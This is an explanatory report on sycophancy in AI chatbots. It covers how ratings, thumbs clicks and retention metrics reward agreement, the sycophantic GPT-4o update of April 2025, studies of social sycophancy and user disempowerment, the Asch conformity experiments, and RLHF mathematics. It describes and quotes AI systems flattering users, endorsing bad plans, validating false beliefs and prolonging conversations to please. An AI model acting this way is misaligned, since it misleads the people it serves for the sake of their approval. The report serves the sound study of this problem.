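# Engagement optimisation, agreement and conformity in AI systems and their users

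## What it means to reward agreement

Companies that build AI chatbots train and select them partly on how people react to their answers. Raters pick the better of two answers, users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company counts how many users come back the next day. These reactions reflect the quality of the answers, but also people's liking for answers that agree with them, praise them or repeat what they already expected. A chatbot tuned to these reactions can therefore become more agreeable without becoming more accurate. Researchers call such unwarranted agreement sycophancy. People can also come under pressure to agree, since someone who wants a good score or an approving reply may learn to give the expected answer. Social psychologists were studying this behaviour, which they call conformity, long before chatbots existed.

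Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an opinion on a plan for a meal-kit company. Each weekly box sells for $30. Ingredients cost $19, and packing and delivery cost $15, so the company loses $4 on every box. The user blames the loss on small scale and forecasts a profit at 10,000 subscribers. But nothing in the plan makes either cost fall as orders grow, so with 10,000 subscribers the company would lose $40,000 a week. The user has spent months on the plan and intends to launch in a single city.

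### From reactions to rewards

A reward signal is a number given to a learning system, or a person, to show how good a response was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem by the company behind ChatGPT, describes how these signals are used to train a language model, the text-producing program inside a chatbot. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses and rates them. It then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating depends on correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the response, and the weight given to each affects how the finished model behaves.

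Users can like an answer that is wrong. The meal-kit founder can click thumbs-up seconds after reading a compliment, but the losses come months later and probably never reach the training data. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", though it had made several changes at once and suspected that together they had caused the problem.

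Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product, such as how long conversations last, how many people return each day, and how many still use the product after a month. Unlike a rating, it does not record the user's opinion. A founder who returns every evening to work on a plan that will fail adds as much to engagement as one who returns because the advice was good. Engagement can shape a chatbot even if developers never train the model on it. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It uses the results to help decide which version to release to everyone else.

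Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of turning people's preferences into a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences and can score new text. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure shifts the language model towards the answers that scored highly. The mathematics of this procedure determines how far a slight preference for agreement can grow.

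A comparison records which answer the rater chose, but not why. If a rater prefers the warmer of two verdicts on the meal-kit plan, the reward model may learn to score warmth, length or praise. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and notes that training can reinforce agreement with the user when the preference data give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident. Besides RLHF, developers now also train models on problems whose answers software can verify, such as mathematics. This could teach a model to get the founder's sum right, but it is much harder to verify automatically whether the model brings up the sum when the founder has asked only for an opinion.

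### Sycophancy, factual and social

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the merits do not warrant it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word traditionally implies a person who flatters for gain. A chatbot can be sycophantic without such a motive, because training can make agreeable answers more likely whether or not anything inside the chatbot resembles a wish to please.

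*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions of sycophancy, which vary in what they count. A popular one, it notes, comes from Sharma and colleagues, who define sycophancy as a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes this definition precise for factual questions. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's response and *y\** the true answer. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, and genuine when *y* = *c* and the claim is true. The experimenters analysed only cases in which the model gave *y\** in reply to a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. The same test works for the meal-kit plan. If a chatbot finds the $4 loss in an anonymous table of costs but endorses the profit forecast for the proud founder, the endorsement is sycophantic.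 If it cannot find the loss in either case, the problem is its arithmetic.

Matters of opinion have no correct answer *y\** to compare against, so researchers look for changes in the model's position. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model shifting from correcting a user's false claim to accepting it, and opinion sycophancy as a model shifting from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as its own.

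A reply can also flatter without containing a single false statement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. The reply may affirm that image or avoid anything that would threaten it. They measure four forms:

- validation of the user's feelings and perspective, even when that is harmful;
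- indirectness, where the user needs clear guidance and gets vague suggestions;
- acceptance of the user's framing, flawed premises included;
- moral endorsement of whichever side of a conflict the user happens to be on.

If a founder asks how to find 10,000 subscribers when the business has a different problem, and the chatbot just supplies a competent marketing plan, that is sycophancy of framing. Every sentence in the plan may be true, but the founder still believes that the problem is too few subscribers.

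Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human respondents, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60%. The human figures come from crowdsourced answers, which may be blunter than good advice should be. The researchers treat them as a pragmatic baseline and leave open what an ideal reply would be. Their test of moral sycophancy avoids this problem. They chose posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, using only those in which the crowd had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the wrongdoer's side. In 48% of pairs, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Lenient moral standards cannot explain that result, because no consistent standard would clear both. These rates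 describe models from 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a narrower test in a study of personal guidance that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Much of the gap between 9% and 72% may come from the definitions, because the ELEPHANT benchmark counts comforting someone as validation even where comfort is appropriate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment, or fitting a reply to the person, and epistemic integrity, or keeping it faithful to the evidence. It grades cases by how much integrity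 the reply gives up and by the possible consequences, so overpraising a birthday poem would be graded differently from overpraising a plan for someone's savings.

### Conformity

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* defines conformity as people adjusting their behaviour, opinions and attitudes to those of the majority, even when they privately disagree. The best-known demonstration is a set of experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated a college student in a group of seven to nine young men who had to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student answered. The 123 students in the main series gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices on those rounds, whereas people judging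 such lines alone err less than 1% of the time.

The students erred on 3.6% of choices against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities raised the rate little further. With one truthful ally, they made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. About a quarter of the students never yielded. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects to textbook accounts that omit this, because roughly two-thirds of all answers under pressure were independent.

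Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found the effect again, with an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25%. They also asked the students five yes-or-no political questions. The share who agreed that trade unions should have more power was 72% when the planted group said so and 29% when it said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

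These percentages don't measure how many people changed their minds. In interviews afterwards, some of Asch's most yielding students reported concluding "I am wrong, they are right", while others had gone along so as "not to spoil your results". Private answers help to separate the two. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 14 students wrote their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the public rate, so most of the yielding seems to have depended on an audience. The sample was small, though, and the privacy was incomplete because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

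Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named the two processes normative and informational influence, terms psychologists still use. Their paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defines normative influence as pressure to meet another's expectations, and informational influence as accepting what another says as evidence about reality. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* links informational influence to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Under normative influence, people can say things they do not believe.

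Deutsch and Gerard also found that a reward can increase conformity. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made an average of 5.92 errors in the majority's direction. In a second condition, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to every member of the most accurate groups, and the average rose to 12.47. The prize was for accuracy, but each student's chance of winning depended on the others, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned an obligation to the group. The Swiss francs in Bern went to individuals and reduced errors. In the face-to-face version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer on a sheet of paper before hearing anyone else's worked better still, reducing average errors from 7.08 to 1.67.

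For studying rewarded agreement, it is useful to define conformity narrowly, as shifting one's answers or beliefs towards what is expected because it is expected, not because of new evidence. A founder who drops a profit forecast after checking the chatbot's arithmetic has not conformed. Under this definition, some of the people counted in Asch's error rate did not conform either, because they sincerely took seven matching reports as evidence about the lines.

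### Two directions of agreement

In system-side agreement, ratings, clicks or usage figures reward the system for agreeing with the user. The chatbot's answers move towards the view the user already holds. A user who mistakes such an answer for an outside opinion then has an apparent reason to hold that view more firmly.

In user-side agreement, the user is rewarded for giving the answer that the system or other people expect. Suppose the founder submits the plan to a program that scores business pitches by how closely they resemble pitches that investors have funded. The founder notices that "platform" and "recurring revenue" raise the score and rewrites the pitch around them, as do a thousand other founders.

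System-side and user-side agreement are expected to affect a population differently. Give each user's stated answer a position *s* on some scale, and let *m* be the expected answer. If every user moves a fraction λ of the way towards *m*, the new answer is (1 − λ)*s* + λ*m*, and the distance between any two users shrinks by the factor 1 − λ. With λ = 0.3, answers that were ten points apart are now seven apart. System-side agreement has no common *m*. A system can tell a thousand founders with a thousand different plans that each plan is excellent, and they will stay as far apart as before but become more confident. Researchers should therefore measure changes in each person's confidence to detect system-side effects, and the spread between people to detect user-side effects. Even if the spread shrinks, people may have changed only what they say, not what they think.

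The same product can agree with its users and make them more alike. A writing assistant might praise a founder's forecast while suggesting the same stock phrases it suggests to everyone. The founder would then be more certain of the business but describe it more like other people describe theirs.

Asch's results do not automatically apply to chatbots. His students faced a group of peers, and a single opponent hardly changed their answers. A chatbot is also alone, and it has no facial expression to show disapproval. But a user may think it has expertise, which would add informational influence, and the founder's forecast is much harder to judge than the length of a line. Asch also suspected that subjects in earlier studies of influence had given answers "which they thought good subjects were expected to give". If so, the expectation came from the experimenter who recorded the answers and did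 not require a majority.

### Coherent divergence

It is not enough to reward disagreement instead of agreement. This report uses "coherent divergence" as a working term for an answer that departs from the expected one and is consistent, reasoned and open to checking. There is no settled literature under that name. The founder has claimed that it is best to start in one city and that 10,000 subscribers will bring a profit. Four possible replies show where the term applies.

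| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes | What the founder can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranted agreement | "Yes, start in one city. Short delivery routes let you test demand before you pay for a second depot." | Act on it, because the claim is sound and the reason is visible. The loss on each box still needs raising. |
| Sycophancy | "This is a brilliant plan, and you clearly know your market. Once you reach 10,000 subscribers, the profits will follow." | Feel encouraged and lose $40,000 a week. |
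| Empty contradiction | "I disagree. Meal kits never work, and yours will fail too." | Very little. The same words would fit a plan with healthy margins. |
| Coherent divergence | "You lose $4 on each box, so more subscribers mean a bigger loss. If collection points cut packing and delivery from $15 to $8, you would gain $3 a box. Can you get a quote?" | Check the subtraction, then ring the courier. |

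The empty contradiction happens to be right that the business will fail as planned, but the founder can't tell it from a lucky guess. Contrarianism produces many replies like this, because it means deciding to disagree before looking at the plan. Random suggestions are also unexpected, but they need not be relevant. Advice to deliver the boxes by hot-air balloon would surprise the founder without bearing on the costs. Rudeness affects only tone, so adding an insult to the reply about collection points would not make it more coherent. A coherent reply can still be wrong. If the founder mistyped the cost of ingredients, the reply about collection points is wrong, but the founder can use its reasoning to look for the mistake.

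Asch found that dissent can have some value even when it is wrong. In one variation, a planted dissenter chose a line that was even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and the students' errors dropped to 9%. Hearing the group disagree was enough for many of them to report what they saw. But the students could already see the correct answer and needed only the confidence to give it. The founder has already looked at the figures and missed the flaw, so a "no" without an explanation doesn't help reveal the loss.

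Agreement is often correct. If the founder raises the price of the box to $38, the company earns $4 on each one, and the right answer to "will this make money on every sale?" is yes. A chatbot that kept objecting would then mislead the founder as surely as the flatterer did. Any scheme that rewards unexpected answers therefore also needs to test whether they are coherent.

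## What ratings, clicks and return visits measure

Developers rarely learn how a chatbot's advice turned out, so they rely on reactions they can collect quickly and in large numbers. Each kind of reaction leaves out something different.

| Signal | What it records | Who supplies it, and when | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid rater's comparison | Which of two or more answers is better | A contractor, on reading answers to someone else's question | Whether the advice worked for the person who needed it |
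| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval | Any user who chooses to click, usually during the conversation | Everyone who doesn't click, and errors the user hasn't noticed |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | The user, when the company offers a choice | Faults that both answers share |
| Conversation length | How many messages the user sends | Software, automatically | Why the user kept writing |
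| Retention | Whether the user comes back on a later day | Software, days or weeks afterwards | Whether coming back did the user any good |

None of the five includes the view of anyone else the answer affects, such as the founder's business partner or the courier with an unpaid invoice.

### Comparisons by raters and users

Paying people to compare responses is slow. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) puts the number needed at tens of thousands of ranked responses for each system. A careful rater could find the $4 loss in the meal-kit plan, and has no personal reason to enjoy praise of someone else's business. But the rater does the comparison before the founder launches, so the rating can't reflect how the business turns out.

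In a side-by-side choice, the company shows a user two answers to the user's own question. The user knows better than any contractor what the question was for. The user is also the person the answer praises or criticises, so the founder, unlike the contractor, has a reason to pick the kinder verdict. Both users and contractors only compare the two answers with each other, so if neither answer mentions the loss, one of them still wins.

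### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found these ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, in 2% of conversations. Rates may differ in consumer products, but the users who click are self-selected. Researchers can instead infer satisfaction from the user's next message, which gave them something to analyse in about 67% of the same tool's conversations. These messages are also hard to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback noisy as a learning signal, and had to consider whether users were complaining about a bad answer, a refusal, or the result of their own unclear prompt.

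Users can also rate a response before they discover that it was misleading. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who had been "deeply convinced that my project would be successful" and later felt foolish for trusting the praise. A thumbs-up from a user who is still convinced counts as a success in the data.

The largest test of what users reward with a thumbs-up is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study of conversations with Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could push someone in any of these directions. In some flagged conversations,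 Claude confirmed a user's story of organised persecution. In others, it called a user's partner "narcissistic" or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analysed.

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher percentage of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

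The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had adopted a false belief, the thumbs-up rate was still above the baseline. When they had acted on Claude's moral verdict or sent its words as their own, the rate was substantially below it, and those conversations often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". This makes sense, because users don't know that a belief they have adopted is false, but they may find out within minutes that a message they sent went badly. Ratings seem to reflect the harms that users recognise. They don't include the views of other people affected, such as the ex-partner who received the message.

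The study can't show that users approved of the harmful part of a conversation. They might have rated a better reply just as highly, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. But the pattern appeared in every subject area, so it does not arise merely because people enjoy talking about some subjects more than others.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct the problem. They used Claude to generate prompts that invited disempowering replies, kept 360 of them, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the preference model picked the reply it scored highest from larger and larger sets, the share of disempowering picks changed little. This suggests that training against this model would leave such replies about as common as before. Because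 the prompts were artificial, the result is little evidence of how often these replies occur in real use.

### Conversation length and return visits

Without asking users anything, software can log how long they chat and whether they return. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues used such logs to train a reward model at Chai Research, whose app offered chatbots that played friends, mentors and fictional characters. They defined conversation length as the average number of messages a user sends per session, and day-30 retention as the fraction of users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

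The researchers labelled each chatbot reply according to what the user did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging (*y* = 1) if the user sent another message and unengaging (*y* = 0) if the conversation ended. Another scheme gave a 0 to any reply that the user asked the chatbot to regenerate. Using a collection of 50 million partial conversations, the researchers trained a small reward model to estimate *P*(*y* = 1), the probability that a reply was engaging given the conversation so far. The chatbot, a version of the open model GPT-J they had fine-tuned on novels, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and users saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

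The team measured the effect with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In groups of 10,000 new users, it raised retention by more than 30%. These gains are relative, so if 10 of every 100 users had been returning, a 30% increase would raise that to 13.

In one thirty-day test, the researchers compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model at all.

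| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve retention. People may write again because a reply fascinated them, or because it confused them and they want to correct it. Server speed also affects conversation length, which fell by 3% when the researchers delayed replies by one second.

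Because users were assigned to groups at random, Chai could conclude that the reward model brought more people back, but not that those people were better off. The researchers didn't measure whether the selected replies were more agreeable, so the experiment isn't evidence of sycophancy. GPT-J was also far weaker than today's chatbots. The experiment is of historical interest because a company trained a model directly on what users did, without paid raters, and retained more users.

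### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, favourable user signals helped OpenAI decide to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Besides the added thumbs signal, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that primary signal was.

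An invented example shows how a reward can come to favour flattery without anyone deciding that accuracy matters less. Suppose the total reward is *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × approval. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With *w* = 0.8, the candid reply gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.58. With *w* = 0.5, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses once *w* drops below 5/9, although both replies are as accurate as before.

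Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

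The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later, longer post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

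*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a more detailed account. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put a handful of them into A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's two public explanations do not mention the result on daily return. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the newspaper reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by then.

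The newspaper and the company also differ on what OpenAI knew. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account suggests that some staff had identified the problem quite precisely.

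Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the update's sycophancy to a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI's own early assessment attributed it to a combination of changes. The rollback did not get rid of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose gains in mathematics, science and coding it wanted to keep. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

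The A/B tests were probably accurate about what they measured. A small group of people tried HH, liked it and came back. But the tests did not count how often HH praised bad ideas. After launch, one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

### Accuracy and approval in an experiment

A product update changes many things at once, so Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, kept the model constant and varied its instructions. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with three personas and a baseline that had no persona instructions. The objective persona had to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and criticised only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of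 accuracy.

When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective persona finished with 81.9% correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona with 8.7%. Without that pressure, all four scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test. The instructions changed how readily the model gave in but had little effect on what it knew.

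Next, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the personas: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They liked the objective persona least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The hard-sycophantic persona averaged 4.47 for respect, and the baseline averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. That may be because the baseline was already very agreeable. In tests with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral, it took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time.

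Conversation length did not reflect the difference in approval. Participants averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges per discussion whichever persona they had, though a limit of seven may have hidden a larger effect. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from the personas, and the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. A company would have marked the objective persona down if it looked only at ratings, but not if it looked only at chat length or email quality.

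The policy questions had no correct answers, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test, so the results don't show that people preferred inaccurate answers. The instructions also changed tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. Naveed and Fain cite earlier experiments that found people trust and prefer sycophantic replies. Their own experiment adds that approval can stop rising once an assistant is agreeable enough.

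### In defence of user feedback

OpenAI still regards thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Chai's experiments fit this view and suggest that users' complaints can be more informative than their praise. Predicting which replies users would ask to regenerate improved retention far more than predicting which would keep them typing. About 84% of Chai's star ratings were the maximum of four, and a reward model that targeted four-star replies produced no clear gain in conversation length. A reward model that only avoided one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

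User feedback also helped to end the GPT-4o episode. The evaluations had missed the problem, but the public noticed it within two days. Some people also want warmth for good reasons. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and one contributor, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming style. A company that ignored its users would have to rely on its own taste instead.

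The argument for return visits is similar. People go back to tools that work, and Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is most convincing when users can check the result. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code and gets an error will click thumbs-down or try a competitor, but the meal-kit founder gets no error message when the business advice is bad. A retention figure can therefore be a good measure of the chatbot's code while being a poor measure of its business advice.

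### What developers report, and what they aim for

Developers now report on sycophancy themselves, mostly by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document of test results it published with the model in June 2026, describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also records a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Pushing a model away from flattery can evidently make it too negative. In its study of personal guidance, which sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship advice and also improved on other subjects.

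Google made a similar statement about Gemini 3, a model from late 2025, announcing that it "shows reduced sycophancy", according to *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026). It is hard to tell from that phrase how large the reduction was. Keough (2026) argues in *The Granularity Gap*, an outside audit of three Gemini generations, that even pass-or-fail tests hide differences of degree. The audit instead scores 8,830 responses on five-point scales.

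OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handled emotional reliance better than GPT-5.6 Sol did in difficult test conversations with users under 18. The test measures whether the model lets a teenager become dependent on it. This problem is related to agreeing with false claims, but it can occur without any false agreement.

Outside studies disagree about whether models across the industry are becoming more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in successive models and found no substantial upward trend in either. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in AI models. Nearly half of the weaknesses studied had disappeared, on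 average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing with the user. In the same month, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported a finding by UNESCO and University College London that users could quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts.

These results and the developers' own can both be true. A model can do better than its predecessor on a company's test of relationship advice and still give in to users on climate science, so the reported gains are best read as gains on particular tests.

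The companies' stated goals emphasise users' long-term interests. Anthropic calls protecting user wellbeing a core priority. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* says that after a launch the company asks for user feedback, studies its logs for patterns of adoption, and uses both to improve its models and products. OpenAI told The New York Times that it aims for "healthy engagement".

In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's system card of September 2026 states that its model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. A count of daily active users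 does not separate people in such relationships from other users.

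## How training turns a preference for agreement into a habit

When training turns people's ratings into a reward, a slight preference for agreement can grow, stay the same or shrink. Researchers have worked out when each happens. They have also found a good deal of agreement in models before any training on preferences.

### Early evidence from raters and reward models

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using five assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user said they liked it. They also dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake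 on 98% of questions.

To test whether human preferences could be responsible, the team examined 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

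The researchers then tested the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote or generated three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive defence of the mistake. The reward model scored the defence above the bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction gives the user nothing to check, so this figure is weaker evidence of a bias towards agreement than it looks. The reward model usually scored explained corrections above the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

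Crowd-workers without internet access compared the same corrections and defences of misconceptions, each with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of them couldn't tell which answer was right. The workers weren't rewarding flattery of their own opinions, because they didn't hold these beliefs.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, though a version of the reward model prompted to favour truthful answers did better. During reinforcement learning, two of the three measures rose. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Raters' general preference for agreement can't explain this pattern by itself, because it doesn't predict when optimisation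 will increase sycophancy.

### From comparisons to a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive that prediction mathematically. They begin with the reward model, which in most training pipelines follows a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that raters prefer *y* to another answer *y′* is

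*P*(*y* beats *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, finding the rewards that best reproduce the raters' choices.

Suppose the meal-kit founder wrongly tells the chatbot that 10,000 subscribers will make the company profitable. Let *A* = 1 for answers that endorse the claim and *A* = 0 for answers that correct it. If raters pick the endorsement 62% of the time, the fitted reward for endorsing will be 0.5 higher than for correcting. Only the difference affects the probabilities, so the rewards could be 1.0 and 0.5, or 11.0 and 10.5.

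Real endorsements and corrections vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues pair every endorsement with every correction, convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap, the average reward for endorsing minus the average reward for correcting. A positive average then means the reward model favours agreement.

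Endorsements can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn a lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten endorsements beat a typical correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time, endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds of winning, however, are about −0.09, so corrections earn the higher average reward. A strong dislike of blatant flattery can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. If the formula fits the raters' choices badly, even the sign of the average log-odds can mislead, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case where it does.

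### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

The next step trains the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from how it behaved before. Formally, it maximises the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. The best possible solution has a simple form:

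new probability of *y* = base probability of *y* × exp(β × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

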